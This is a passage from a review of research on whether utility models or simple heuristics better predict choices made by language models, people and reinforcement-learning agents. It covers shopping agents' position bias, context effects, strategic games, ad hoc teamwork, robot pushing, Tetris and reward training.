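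If each option has a value of its own, adding a third investment that is worse than both others should not change the odds between the first two. For Gemma 4, the average result corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in those odds. The model could still rank the two investments in the same order, but how strongly it preferred one depended on what else was on the list.

### The top row and the first offer

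The order of options matters more when people let an AI agent shop for them. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They arranged the products at random, varied their prices, ratings, reviews and labels, and recorded what Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought. They then fitted a logit model in which a product's utility depended on its position as well as its features.

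Their position weights imply the following chances of buying each of eight identical products. Without any preference for position, every chance would be 12.5%.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first column | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second column | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third column | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth column | 15% | 12% | 17% |
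| Whole bottom row | 23% | 26% | 41% |

Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce its effect. The effect also remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain list of product data, so page layout alone can't explain it. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the agent's preference moved from the bottom row to the top.

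Language model agents sometimes failed to choose a product that was clearly best. When one of eight otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. The agents made fewer mistakes as the rating difference grew.

A heuristic with thresholds could produce such mistakes. An agent that treats a 0.1 difference in ratings as a tie would have to choose by something else, such as position. A noisy utility model also predicts fewer mistakes as the difference grows, but it predicts that they disappear gradually, whereas the heuristic predicts that they disappear suddenly at the threshold. Testing this would require varying the difference in many small steps.

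*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. All the language models were biased towards the first proposal the customer's agent received, whether they were choosing a Mexican restaurant or a contractor.

A language model that usually picks the first option resembles a satisficer, but a model that favours whatever comes first would behave the same way if most first options were acceptable. A satisficer rejects a first option that is not good enough, and the quality of later options does not affect whether it accepts the first. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the quality of the first option and of those that follow.

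Satisficing is a less natural explanation for the results in the mock shop. All eight products appeared together, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle columns. An agent that read from left to right and took the first acceptable product would have favoured the first column.

### The same jam on a different shopping trip

In September 2026, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, published a test of a cognitive theory of how context changes people's choices. Someone who thinks of jam as a treat should pay more attention to its quality, and someone who thinks of it as a staple should pay more attention to its price. In the theory, an option's value is

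u = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

and the context changes the weights α_Q and α_P.

Sun and colleagues had twelve language models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Some prompts suggested pleasure, for instance by mentioning a recent reward, and others suggested an ordinary purchase. On average, the language models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested pleasure. People's choices shift in much the same way.

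The weights usually did not shift as the theory predicts. In the ten language models where the researchers could measure them, only 26% of the combinations of language model and prompt type showed the predicted pattern of lower sensitivity to price and higher sensitivity to quality. In 12%, both weights shifted the opposite way, and the rest matched the theory on only one weight. The language models still made sensible trade-offs within each context, since higher prices always made them less likely to choose the premium version and higher quality made them more likely to.

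Some of these shifts may not be mistakes. One ordinary prompt describes a routine replacement "without overpaying", which is a good reason to buy the cheaper version. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account is a weaker reason to buy the expensive one, especially when the shopper keeps any unspent balance, but the gift card still raised premium choices by 36%. A utility model with fixed weights for price and quality, fitted to choices in one such context, would predict choices in the other poorly.

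### Does capability make choices more utility-like?

None of these studies tested the strongest public language models as of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Freedman and Toni used only smaller models. Sun and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the most capable model in any of the studies was GPT-5.6 Terra.

GPT-5.6 Terra was one of nine language models tested by Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The questions were whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision. They used some of the answers to infer a single degree of belief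 z, between 0 and 1, and predicted the others from it:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b ln(z / (1 − z))

P is the probability of taking an action, such as testing the patient, and a and b are free parameters for each question.

For the most capable language models, this one number correctly ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of held-out answers. It predicted the answers of weaker models much less accurately. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

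Smolin and Wilder also worded the same decision in different ways. They might tell the model to act if the chance is above one third, tell it that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it does not. The bet is worth taking if 2p > 1 − p, so someone who maximizes expected value acts above one third in every version. Weaker language models often required a higher probability before accepting the bet. In the strongest models, such differences had largely disappeared.

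In the shopping experiments by Sun and colleagues, more capable models were not less sensitive to context. Context shifted the choices of Gemma 3 27B about three times as much as those of the smaller Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were also more sensitive on average than Qwen3-32B. Reasoning before answering did not reduce the effect in any of four Qwen3 models, and it increased the effect in two.

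Freedman and Toni's weighted rule did not reliably predict choices better when the models reasoned, either. It predicted an average of 83% of choices without reasoning and 78% with it. Much of the drop came from Ministral-3-14B, which was trained separately for each setting.

These results are easier to reconcile if capability helps most when the prompt sets the goal. Choices based on expected payoffs or stated thresholds have a right answer, and training in mathematical reasoning makes a language model better at finding it. Ge and colleagues found that Qwen and Olmo models with such training chose more like expected-payoff maximizers than their conversational versions did. A choice between two jars of jam doesn't specify how much quality is worth, so a capable language model may respond to hints about what the shopper wants. Larger language models ranked the outcomes used by Mazeika and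 colleagues more consistently, even though those outcomes had no right ranking either, but the wording of the question stayed the same in that study.

Developers can also train a model directly to have a particular preference. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β, one nearly risk-neutral and one more risk-averse, and its choices then closely matched those targets.

A language model that makes more consistent choices does not necessarily rely less on heuristics. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's answers about a patient agree with one another, not how it judged the patient. The model could weigh every measurement or decide mainly by age, and a single belief might predict its answers equally well in both cases. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary the measurements separately, fit a weighted rule and a lexicographic rule to the model's answers,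 and compare how well each predicts its answers about new patients.

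## Play in games: simple rules against equilibrium

Predicting play from a Nash equilibrium requires assuming that players correctly anticipate one another's moves and choose the best responses. Most rival models drop one or both assumptions, and under the simplest rules a player doesn't think about the opponent at all.

### Choosing a row

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) used a version of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs. The table shows how many points each move earns.

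| Player's move | Opponent plays Rock | Opponent plays Paper | Opponent plays Scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.33 |
| Paper | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Scissors | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.67 |

In equilibrium, both players choose Rock a quarter of the time, Paper half the time and Scissors a quarter of the time. Against an opponent who plays this way, every move earns 2 points on average, so neither player gains by changing.

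A simple heuristic is to choose the row with the highest average payoff, which is Rock. A player who follows it considers only their own payoffs, not the opponent's.

In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. Since a level-0 opponent is equally likely to make each move, the expected payoff of a row is the average of its payoffs, and the level-1 player chooses Rock. A level-2 player expects Rock and chooses Paper.

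Level 1 and the highest-average rule make the same prediction in every game, so the same behavior can count as maximization with a naive belief or as a heuristic that ignores the opponent's payoffs. If a level-1 model predicts choices better than equilibrium does, that is good evidence for limited reasoning, but it does not show whether players form any belief about their opponent.

Players also make mistakes, and these are usually rarer when they cost more. Quantal response expresses this as

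P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b))

where u is the expected payoff of a move, the sum covers all available moves, and λ is the player's precision. With λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and with a very large λ they nearly always choose the best move. The table compares the predictions for this game.

| Model | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | .25 | .50 | .25 |
| Highest average payoff, or level 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
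| Level 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest possible payoff | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest worst payoff | tie | tie | 0 |
| Level 1 with quantal response, λ = 3 | .67 | .24 | .09 |

A level-1 player earns .67 points less on average by choosing Scissors than by choosing Rock, and .33 less by choosing Paper, so Scissors is the rarer mistake. With a constant error rate, both mistakes would be equally common. In a quantal response equilibrium, both players make larger mistakes less often, and each responds to the other's play, including its errors.

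### People's first moves

Researchers study choices made without feedback to test how people reason about a game before they have learned from it. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) combined ten such data sets, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They fitted each model to 90% of the games and scored it by the probability it gave to people's choices in the rest.

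In 82% of the games, at least one player chose an action that no equilibrium allows, so equilibrium alone would have given the data a probability of zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a fitted rate of random errors, and averaged the scores over all equilibria when a game had several. Equilibrium still predicted worse than every behavioral model in eight of the ten data sets and in the pooled data.

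Models with limited steps of reasoning predicted better in some data sets, and models with quantal response in others. Quantal level-k, which combines the two, predicted best overall. Its five free parameters are the shares of level-1 and level-2 players, the precision of each level, and the precision that level-2 players expect of level-1 players. A variant with fewer parameters predicted even better.

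The estimates also show how a missing error term can distort a model. In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player above level 0 best-responds to a mixture of all lower levels and never makes mistakes. Its developers had recommended an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, but Wright and Leyton-Brown put the average between .51 and .59. With an average of .55, the model's Poisson distribution makes 58% of people level-0 players, who choose at random. Many of these people probably reasoned but sometimes made mistakes, which the model can explain only as random play.

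*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) reports 93,460 choices that the researchers collected in 2,416 randomly generated games with two moves per player. They measured each model's completeness, which is the share of the possible improvement over a random forecast that the model achieves, taking a neural network's forecast as the best achievable. All scores come from held-out games.

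| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 1 with quantal response and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2 with precision that depends on the game | 96% |
| Depth of reasoning and precision both depend on the game | 97% |

The level-1 model's 82% is impressive, given that it ignores four of the eight payoffs in each game. But some of its lead over standard equilibrium's 24% comes from its error term, not from the assumption that people reason only one step ahead. Zhu and colleagues included errors and risk aversion in the level-1 model, and standard equilibrium has neither.

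Zhu and colleagues got from 82% to 96% by having a neural network estimate the players' precision from each game's payoffs. People followed expected payoffs less closely in games with, for example, difficult trade-offs between the rows or widely varying payoffs. The researchers built an index of complexity from such features and tested it on 500 new games. People took longer over the more complex games (a correlation of .23) and were less certain that they had chosen well (.24).

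These results support utility models with errors more directly than they support simple rules, but they do not rule out a toolbox of heuristics. If people average their payoffs in easy games and use another heuristic in hard ones, a single-rule model fitted to their choices will have low estimated precision in the hard games.

### A program for each player

In repeated games, players can also learn from earlier rounds. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to look for models of play in rock-paper-scissors. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. The search started from the equilibrium program, which gives each move a probability of one third, and favored programs that predicted accurately and had simple code.

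The human data came from an earlier experiment, in which 411 people each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Seven bots followed fixed patterns, such as moving from Rock to Paper to Scissors, usually with 90% reliability. The other eight searched the player's moves for patterns to exploit. Wang and colleagues had four language models play 20 games against each bot.

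In all five winning programs, the player learns how much each move tends to earn, forecasts the opponent's next move and favours the best response to that forecast. The programs differ in what they track.

| Player | What the program tracks about the opponent | Learned values | Learns from moves not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | how often each move occurs | 27 | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | which move follows each move | 27 | yes |
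| Gemini 2.5 Flash | which move follows each move | 27 | yes |
| GPT-5.1 | which move follows each pair of moves | 27 | yes |
| GPT OSS 120B | how often each move occurs | 3 | yes |

A program with 27 values has one value for each of the three moves after each of the nine possible results of the previous round. Most programs also include a habit, such as repeating the last move.

Counting moves doesn't help much against the bot that goes from Rock to Paper to Scissors, since all three are equally common in the long run. A player who tracks which move follows each move can win about 90% of the rounds. The 27 values in the program for people can still capture such a pattern because they depend on the previous round. People won well above chance against the simpler bots, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 found the patterns sooner and won more often.

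None of the programs accounts for an opponent that may be predicting the player's moves, so Wang and colleagues class all five players as level 1. This limitation hurt people and GPT OSS 120B against the two hardest adaptive bots, which they beat less often than random play would have.

Wang and colleagues ran the search on half of the games and tested the programs on the other half. In the test, they refitted the programs' parameters on one part of the games and scored them on the rest. Their measure, normalized likelihood, is roughly the typical probability that a model gives to the move a player makes. Equilibrium scores .333 for every player, while the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored .491.

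For every player, the best program predicted play significantly better than either equilibrium or a behavioral model in which people learn from payoffs and reason about the opponent. It predicted the play of people and GPT OSS 120B as well as a recurrent neural network did, and predicted the other three players better than the network. The program for people predicted each language model's play less well than that model's own program did.

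The programs' win over the behavioral model is less conclusive than their win over equilibrium. Wang and colleagues had extended an older learning model to keep separate scores for every possible history of two rounds. There are 81 histories and only 300 rounds in a game, so each history would come up fewer than four times if a player's moves were evenly spread. A version based on one round would have had nine histories and might have been a stronger rival. The researchers also used scores on the test games to decide which program to report, which slightly favours the programs.

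Wang and colleagues describe the programs as hypotheses about the players, not as established mechanisms. Nearly all the programs that predicted well used learned values, but the language model that wrote them was told it was an expert in reinforcement learning, among other fields, which may have influenced the kinds of programs it wrote.

These short programs are not fast-and-frugal heuristics. A player following one would update a table of values after every round, add a forecast of the opponent to those values, and choose with errors that depend on the totals. A high score on one part of a total can make up for a low score on another. The study therefore supports learning with errors over equilibrium, but it doesn't show how well a one-line rule would have done, because Wang and colleagues did not test one.

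### After a loss, play what would have won

Experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest what such a rule might look like. They compared six language models with people from earlier studies, using the uneven payoffs shown above. Over many rounds, both the models and the people chose the three moves about equally often, whereas in equilibrium half of all moves are Paper.

The language models also played against two bots, each of which follows its rule 80% of the time. The first bot repeats its move after a win and, after a loss, switches to the move that beats its last one. The second repeats its move after a loss and, after a win, switches to the move that its last one beats. The table shows how many points ahead of the bot each player finished, on average.

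| Player | Bot that repeats after a win | Bot that repeats after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | +6.3 | +24.7 |
| GPT-4o | +36.0 | −23.3 |
| o1 | +24.0 | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +15.3 | −52.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +18.0 | +13.3 |
| Average of six language models | +14.6 | −15.6 |

After losing, many of the language models mostly played the move that would have beaten their opponent's last one. If their Scissors lost to Rock, for example, they mostly played Paper next. Zheng and colleagues found that this habit hardly changed from one bot to the other.

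The habit can explain why the average is positive in one column and negative in the other. If a bot repeats a winning Rock 80% of the time, Paper beats it 80% of the time. If a bot switches from a winning Rock to Scissors 80% of the time, Paper loses to it 80% of the time. A player with this habit would therefore do well against the first bot and badly against the second without understanding either.

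This is the clearest support for a simple rule among the studies of language models in games. The habit could also be a best response to the belief that the opponent will repeat its move, but a player who maximized its payoff would have dropped that belief after losing often enough. People adjusted better, and repeated their own winning moves more often against the bot where doing so was the right response. However, each figure for a language model averages only three matches of 50 rounds, and Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the habit predicts new moves.

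### Where reasoning models reach equilibrium

Zheng and colleagues also used the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two shops' choice between high and low prices. Each player earns 65 if both cooperate and 35 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 100 and the other 10. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the game lasts one round. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

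| What players know about the length | People | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 10 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| No chance of another round | 9 | 3 | 0 | 100 |
| Four rounds | 21 | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| 75% chance of another round each time | 38 | 4 | 1 | 99 |

The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 came very close to equilibrium in the one-round game. The highest-average rule also predicts defection, because defection has an average payoff of 67.5 and cooperation 37.5, so the result does not show that the models worked out an equilibrium.

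When the game may go on, cooperation can be an equilibrium too. If a single defection would end cooperation for good, a player gains by continuing to cooperate when

65/(1 − δ) > 100 + 35δ/(1 − δ)

where δ is the chance of another round. This holds for δ above about .54. With a 75% chance of another round, mutual cooperation is therefore one of the equilibria and pays almost twice as much as mutual defection, yet o1 and DeepSeek-R1 still defected nearly every time. The rule "always defect" describes them about as well as any calculation about the future would.

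Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices depended on how the game was described. "One round" and "no chance of another round" describe the same game, but Claude cooperated 38% of the time under one wording and always under the other. No model based only on payoffs can predict this difference.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, proposes that language models recall a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game instead of working it out. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on two games. In one, each player picks a number between 0 and 100 and tries to match two thirds of the average. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players guess 33 and level-2 players guess 22. The equilibrium is 0. People's first guesses average about 37. Teo also cites a study in which frontier models guessed about 18, which is closer to the equilibrium than people's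 guesses.

The guesses mostly fell as the Qwen models got larger. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every setting, which is less than one step of reasoning from 50 but two steps from 100, since 100 × (2/3)² is 44.44. The level of reasoning assigned to it therefore depends on the starting point the researcher assumes.

In Teo's other game, four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decided how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each player. People usually start by giving about half their tokens and then give less. In the data Teo used, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Average contributions from language models of every size rose slightly. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but rarely cut its contribution in the last round of a game with a fixed end.

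Level-k does not explain these contributions. A token put into the pot costs its owner 0.6 whatever the others do, so a player at any level above 0 who cares only about money contributes nothing. The largest model behaved more like a conditional cooperator, raising its contribution by about half a token or more for each extra token in the others' average contribution. Such a player can still be responding to the others when its contributions are steady. If everybody gives 4 tokens plus 60% of the average contribution, a group that starts at 10 stays at 10. Teo compared the language models' choices with people's but did not test level-k against another model on held-out choices, so the study cannot distinguish a fixed level from a simple rule of reciprocity.

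### Utility with five kinds of imperfection

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, explain similar behavior with the Preference-Behavior Model, which combines a utility function with several ways of falling short of its maximum. They fitted it to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, which played three social dilemmas with a scripted partner for one to five rounds. The prompt stated which rule the partner followed.

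In the public goods game, the players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. In the collective-risk dilemma, they may both lose part of what they kept if they contribute too little together. In the common-pool resource dilemma, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Each choice is a number from 0 to 10. All three games also have an environmental outcome, which does not count towards anyone's earnings. The utility of an outcome is

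U = {m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE} / 10

X is the language model's own total earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is the environmental outcome. The weights on money, inequality and the environment are m, q and e, with m + |q| + e = 1. A negative q means the player likes inequality. The altruism parameter, a, is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's earnings.

Suppose a token contributed to the pot returns .60 to the contributor and pays .80 to the partner, and only money matters. Each token then costs the contributor .40. Contributing raises utility if .80a is greater than .40(1 − a), or when a is above one third. A maximizer with a = .5 contributes all 10 tokens, and one with a = 0 contributes none.

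Five more parameters describe how choices depart from this maximum:

- Imprecision: better moves are more likely, as in quantal response. With a = 0 and a precision of 20, the player above contributes nothing 55% of the time, one token 25% of the time and two tokens 11% of the time.
- One-step planning: on some choices, the player considers only the current round.
- Discounting: later rounds count for less.
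- Repetition: the player tends to repeat the previous choice, or to avoid it.
- Lapses: now and then, the player chooses completely at random.

The probability of a choice is

P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ωP_one] + ε/11

where ε is the lapse rate, ω is the chance of one-step planning, and there are 11 possible choices. P_full and P_one are the choice probabilities with full and one-step planning, including the effects of imprecision and repetition.

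Researchers who assume one-step planning can mistake a selfish player who plans further ahead for an altruist. Suppose the game lasts two rounds and the partner copies the language model's last contribution. A token given in round one costs .40 and brings back .80 in round two. A selfish player who plans ahead therefore contributes everything in round one and nothing in round two. A selfish one-step planner contributes nothing in either round, and so does a selfish player who values the next round less than half as much as the present one.

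### Held-out choices and other games

Abels and colleagues gave the language models 24 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment, and also ran them without a persona. They fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios in a game and predicted choices in the rest. On average, it predicted better than an optimal planner, whether the planner's preferences were prescribed by the persona or fitted, and better than a version with prescribed preferences and fitted imperfections. Fitting the preferences and including the imperfections therefore both improved the predictions.

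Likelihood is an unfair test of the optimal planner because Abels and colleagues gave the planner a precision of 10,000. In the example above, it would give a selfish player a probability of about e^(−400) of contributing one token instead of none, so a single such choice ruins its likelihood score. Accuracy, the share of choices in which the player took the option the model rated most likely, avoids this problem, and the Preference-Behavior Model generally did better on that measure too.

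The researchers then used parameters from one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. In most cases the transferred model was at least as accurate as an optimal planner that knew the prescribed preferences. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best. But the estimated preferences sometimes differed between games. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the weight on the environment averaged .99 in the collective-risk dilemma and .42 in the common-pool resource dilemma.

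Preferences measured outside the games predicted play poorly. Abels and colleagues gave the language models 15 standard or newly designed tests, such as dividing money between themselves and another person. Without a persona, all three models weighted their own and the partner's money about equally in these tests, so the weight a was near .5. In the games, a was close to zero. The models also put much less weight on the environment in the games.

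Abels and colleagues used only the preferences and errors estimated from the tests to predict choices in the last round of each game. The predicted earnings were too low for every language model and every game, because the language models acted more selfishly than the tests had suggested. Poor planning cannot explain this, because there were no later rounds to plan for. Similarly, Zhou and Ackerman found that language models did not work harder for outcomes that matched their stated preferences.

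In their main comparisons, Abels and colleagues test only utility models, so the results support utility models with errors over perfect maximization but not over heuristics. In a one-round public goods game, if players don't care about inequality, each token contributed changes utility by the same amount, so the best contribution is always everything or nothing. A selfish maximizer and a player who follows the rule "contribute nothing" behave identically, apart from errors.

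Changing the returns would distinguish a maximizer from someone following a simple rule. If altruism is .25 and the partner receives .80 per token, a maximizer contributes nothing when the return to the contributor is .60, but everything when it is .90, because each token then costs only .10. Someone who always contributes nothing, or who copies the partner's last contribution, would not respond to the change. The scenarios that Abels and colleagues used already vary both returns, so researchers could score such rules on the same held-out choices.

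## Reinforcement-learning agents: short rules or reward maximizers?

Engineers set the reward when they train a reinforcement-learning agent. Someone who knows the task can therefore predict the agent's actions by working out which ones earn the most reward, without first estimating a utility function. The rival method is to watch the agent and fit a short rule to what it does.

### Guards, attackers and small trees

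In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins a team it has never practised with and has to fit its actions to its teammates'. In *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2022) used ideas from ecological rationality to predict what other agents will do. They tested this in Fort Attack, a computer game in which three guards, one of them the newcomer, defend a fort against three attackers. At each step a player can stay put, move in one of four directions, turn either way or shoot.

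The newcomer predicts each player's next action from 39 numbers. Thirty-six of them give the position, orientation and distances of the six players. The other three are the nearest attacker's distance from the fort, the number of dead attackers and the player's own previous action. Dodampegama and Sridharan built a fast-and-frugal tree, like the one for heart-attack patients, for each possible action. Each tree predicts whether or not the player will take that action, and another decision tree combines these results into one prediction.

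Dodampegama and Sridharan built the trees from 10,000 examples. On new examples, the trees predicted 87% and 85% of actions for two types of attacker, and 85% and 60% for two types of guard. They also tried a regression that pulls its weights towards equal values, much like the regressions with a tallying prior. They preferred the trees after testing both on new examples, but did not report the regression's scores.

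All these players followed policies the researchers wrote by hand, such as staying near the fort and shooting at approaching attackers. A short rule should be able to predict the actions of a player following another short rule, so the 60% for one guard is the more surprising figure. The scores also lack a benchmark. Random guessing among eight actions would be right 12.5% of the time, but always predicting a player's most common action might do much better.

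Fort Attack also comes with four built-in policies, which are neural networks that developers trained over many games (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2023, *Back to the Future*). The newcomer predicted these networks' actions using trees learned only from the hand-written players. According to the published percentages, the guards won 79 of 160 games with the newcomer on the team and 61 without it. The improvement can't be credited to the trees alone, because the newcomer also planned its moves by logical reasoning about the game. The results also don't show how many of the networks' actions the trees predicted correctly.

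The comparison with GPL, a heavier learned model, also measures how well each agent shoots rather than how well it predicts other players. GPL is a graph neural network that trained for 9.6 million steps. The newcomer's shots hit attackers more often than GPL's under three of the four built-in policies and about as often under the fourth.

Dodampegama and Sridharan (2023), in *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, report how accurately fast-and-frugal trees predicted the actions of trained agents in a simulated soccer game. The agents came from six teams in the RoboCup robot soccer competition, and the researchers describe the agents' strategies as the product of probabilistic, deep and reinforcement learning. With data from 300 games per team, the trees predicted 70% to 83% of actions in games of two against two and 66% to 86% in games of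 four against five. The researchers had to infer the actions from changes in the game's state, so some errors may come from wrong labels.

The newcomer's team scored in 79% of the small games with the trees and 67% without them. In the large games, it scored in 30% with the trees and 26% without them. PPAS and PLASTIC, two learned methods trained on far more data, each scored in 80% of the small games and 20% of the large ones. Again, the researchers compared goals, not predictions.

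### When the other players change

A tree learned from one type of player may fail when the player changes tactics. In the later version of Fort Attack, the newcomer keeps several models of each player, each with a score that starts at 100. After every step, a model loses points based on how far its prediction was from what the player did, with position errors counting ten times as much as orientation errors. The newcomer uses the model with the highest score and learns a new one if none fits for several steps.

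To test this, Dodampegama and Sridharan gave the other players a random mix of policies. The table shows the percentage of games the guards won.

| How the newcomer handles its models | Hand-written players | Trained players |
|---|---|---|
| Never revises or switches them | 63 | 47 |
| Switches, with the same penalty for every error | 68 | 45 |
| Switches, with larger penalties for larger errors | 73 | 55 |

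Each figure comes from 150 games, so the eight-point gain against trained players could be due to chance. The gain against hand-written players is a little more convincing.

Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, applied the method in a simulated home, where up to three AI agents help a person, simulated by a logic program, with tasks such as making breakfast. They built the trees from 1,000 examples of hand-coded behavior. Teams took about 10% more steps when the AI agent could not predict its partner. In one run without predictions, the agent kept reaching for the same cupcake and candy bar as its partner, and the tasks took 34 steps instead of 28.

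These studies show that small trees can be useful predictors when there is little data. Dodampegama and Sridharan never tried to predict the other players by assuming that those players maximize their chance of winning, so the studies don't show that trees predict better than an optimization model.

### A robot that clears space

Another approach is to train an agent by reward and then look for a short rule in what it learned. Kiatos, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2021) did this with a simulated robot finger in *Improved Reinforcement Learning Pushing Policies via Heuristic Rules*. The finger had to push a target object until it was more than three centimetres from the nearest of 8 to 13 obstacles.

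They wrote two heuristics for the task. With the global one, the robot finds the emptiest areas of the whole table and pushes the target towards the nearest one. With the local one, it considers only the quarter of the table around the target. The global heuristic succeeded in 97.9% of scenes and the local one in 98.8%.

The trained agent received a reward of 1 for freeing the target, −1 for pushing it off the table and a small penalty for each push. It succeeded in only 89.1% of scenes. An agent that had fully learned to maximize this reward would rarely fail where such simple rules succeed, so this agent had probably not fully learned to do so.

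To compare directions, Kiatos and colleagues used the error

e = ½(1 − cos Δ)

where Δ is the angle between the agent's push and the heuristic's. The error is 0 for the same direction, .5 for a right angle and 1 for opposite directions. They also trained one agent with a penalty for departing from the global heuristic and another with a penalty for departing from the local one. The first penalty moved the agent's pushes clearly closer to the global heuristic. The second hardly changed the errors relative to the local heuristic, from which Kiatos and colleagues conclude that the original agent had already learned something like it.

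This is indirect evidence. The errors would also have stayed the same if the penalty had been too weak to matter, though an equal penalty did work for the global heuristic. The study doesn't report what percentage of pushes either heuristic predicted correctly, and it doesn't compare the heuristics with a reward-maximizing model.

A maximizer might also have pushed towards nearby space. The training discounted future rewards by 10% per push, so a reward ten pushes away counted for about a third of its value. Kiatos and colleagues cite this discounting and the limited length of a push as reasons for the agent to attend to its surroundings. A local rule may therefore be close to the best policy for the discounted reward.

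### Tetris placements with only one sensible answer

Tetris programs usually choose where to drop each piece by giving every possible placement a weighted score for features such as the holes it leaves. In *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016) found that a program can usually choose well without knowing a good scoring function, because of the same three conditions that make simple rules agree with weighted sums in other data: dominance, cumulative dominance and noncompensatory weights.

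*The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that a falling piece has a median of 17 possible placements, which drops to 3 after removing the dominated ones and to 1 when using cumulative dominance. So in at least half of the decisions, a player who knows only the direction and order of the features will make the same choice as one who calculates the full weighted score.

This makes Tetris a poor way to compare the two kinds of model unless researchers pick the positions carefully. Suppose a lexicographic rule and a weighted sum agree on 80% of placements and both predict an agent correctly there. If one predicts 75% of the remaining placements correctly and the other 25%, their overall scores are 95% and 85%. Both scores are high, even though one model is three times as accurate as the other where they disagree.

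### The broken lock

Reward training can also strengthen a rule that no longer works. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models that they trained from scratch on nine million puzzle games. In one puzzle, the player has to open a chest and can use a key or a hammer. A key normally works 80% of the time. But a small share v of chests have changed, and only the hammer opens those. After k failures with the key, the probability that the chest has changed is

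π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × .2^k)

If 5% of chests have changed, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one try left, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability .8(1 − π), so the hammer is better when π is above 44%. A reward maximizer therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

Before reward training, the models mixed their choices, as the player in their training games had. They gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. After reward training, the probabilities were 10% and 77%, closer to the maximizer's choice in both cases.

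Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then made the useful switch from key to hammer rarer in the original games. When the hammer appeared in 1 in 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 models learned to switch if the training used small groups of attempts. When it appeared in at most 1 in 232, none of the 90 models learned to switch. In those runs, training cut the small probability of using the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key still earned most of the rewards.

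The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces those that did better than average. If all of them fail, the model learns nothing. What matters is therefore the number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If a changed chest is in front of the model and each of N attempts does this with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^N

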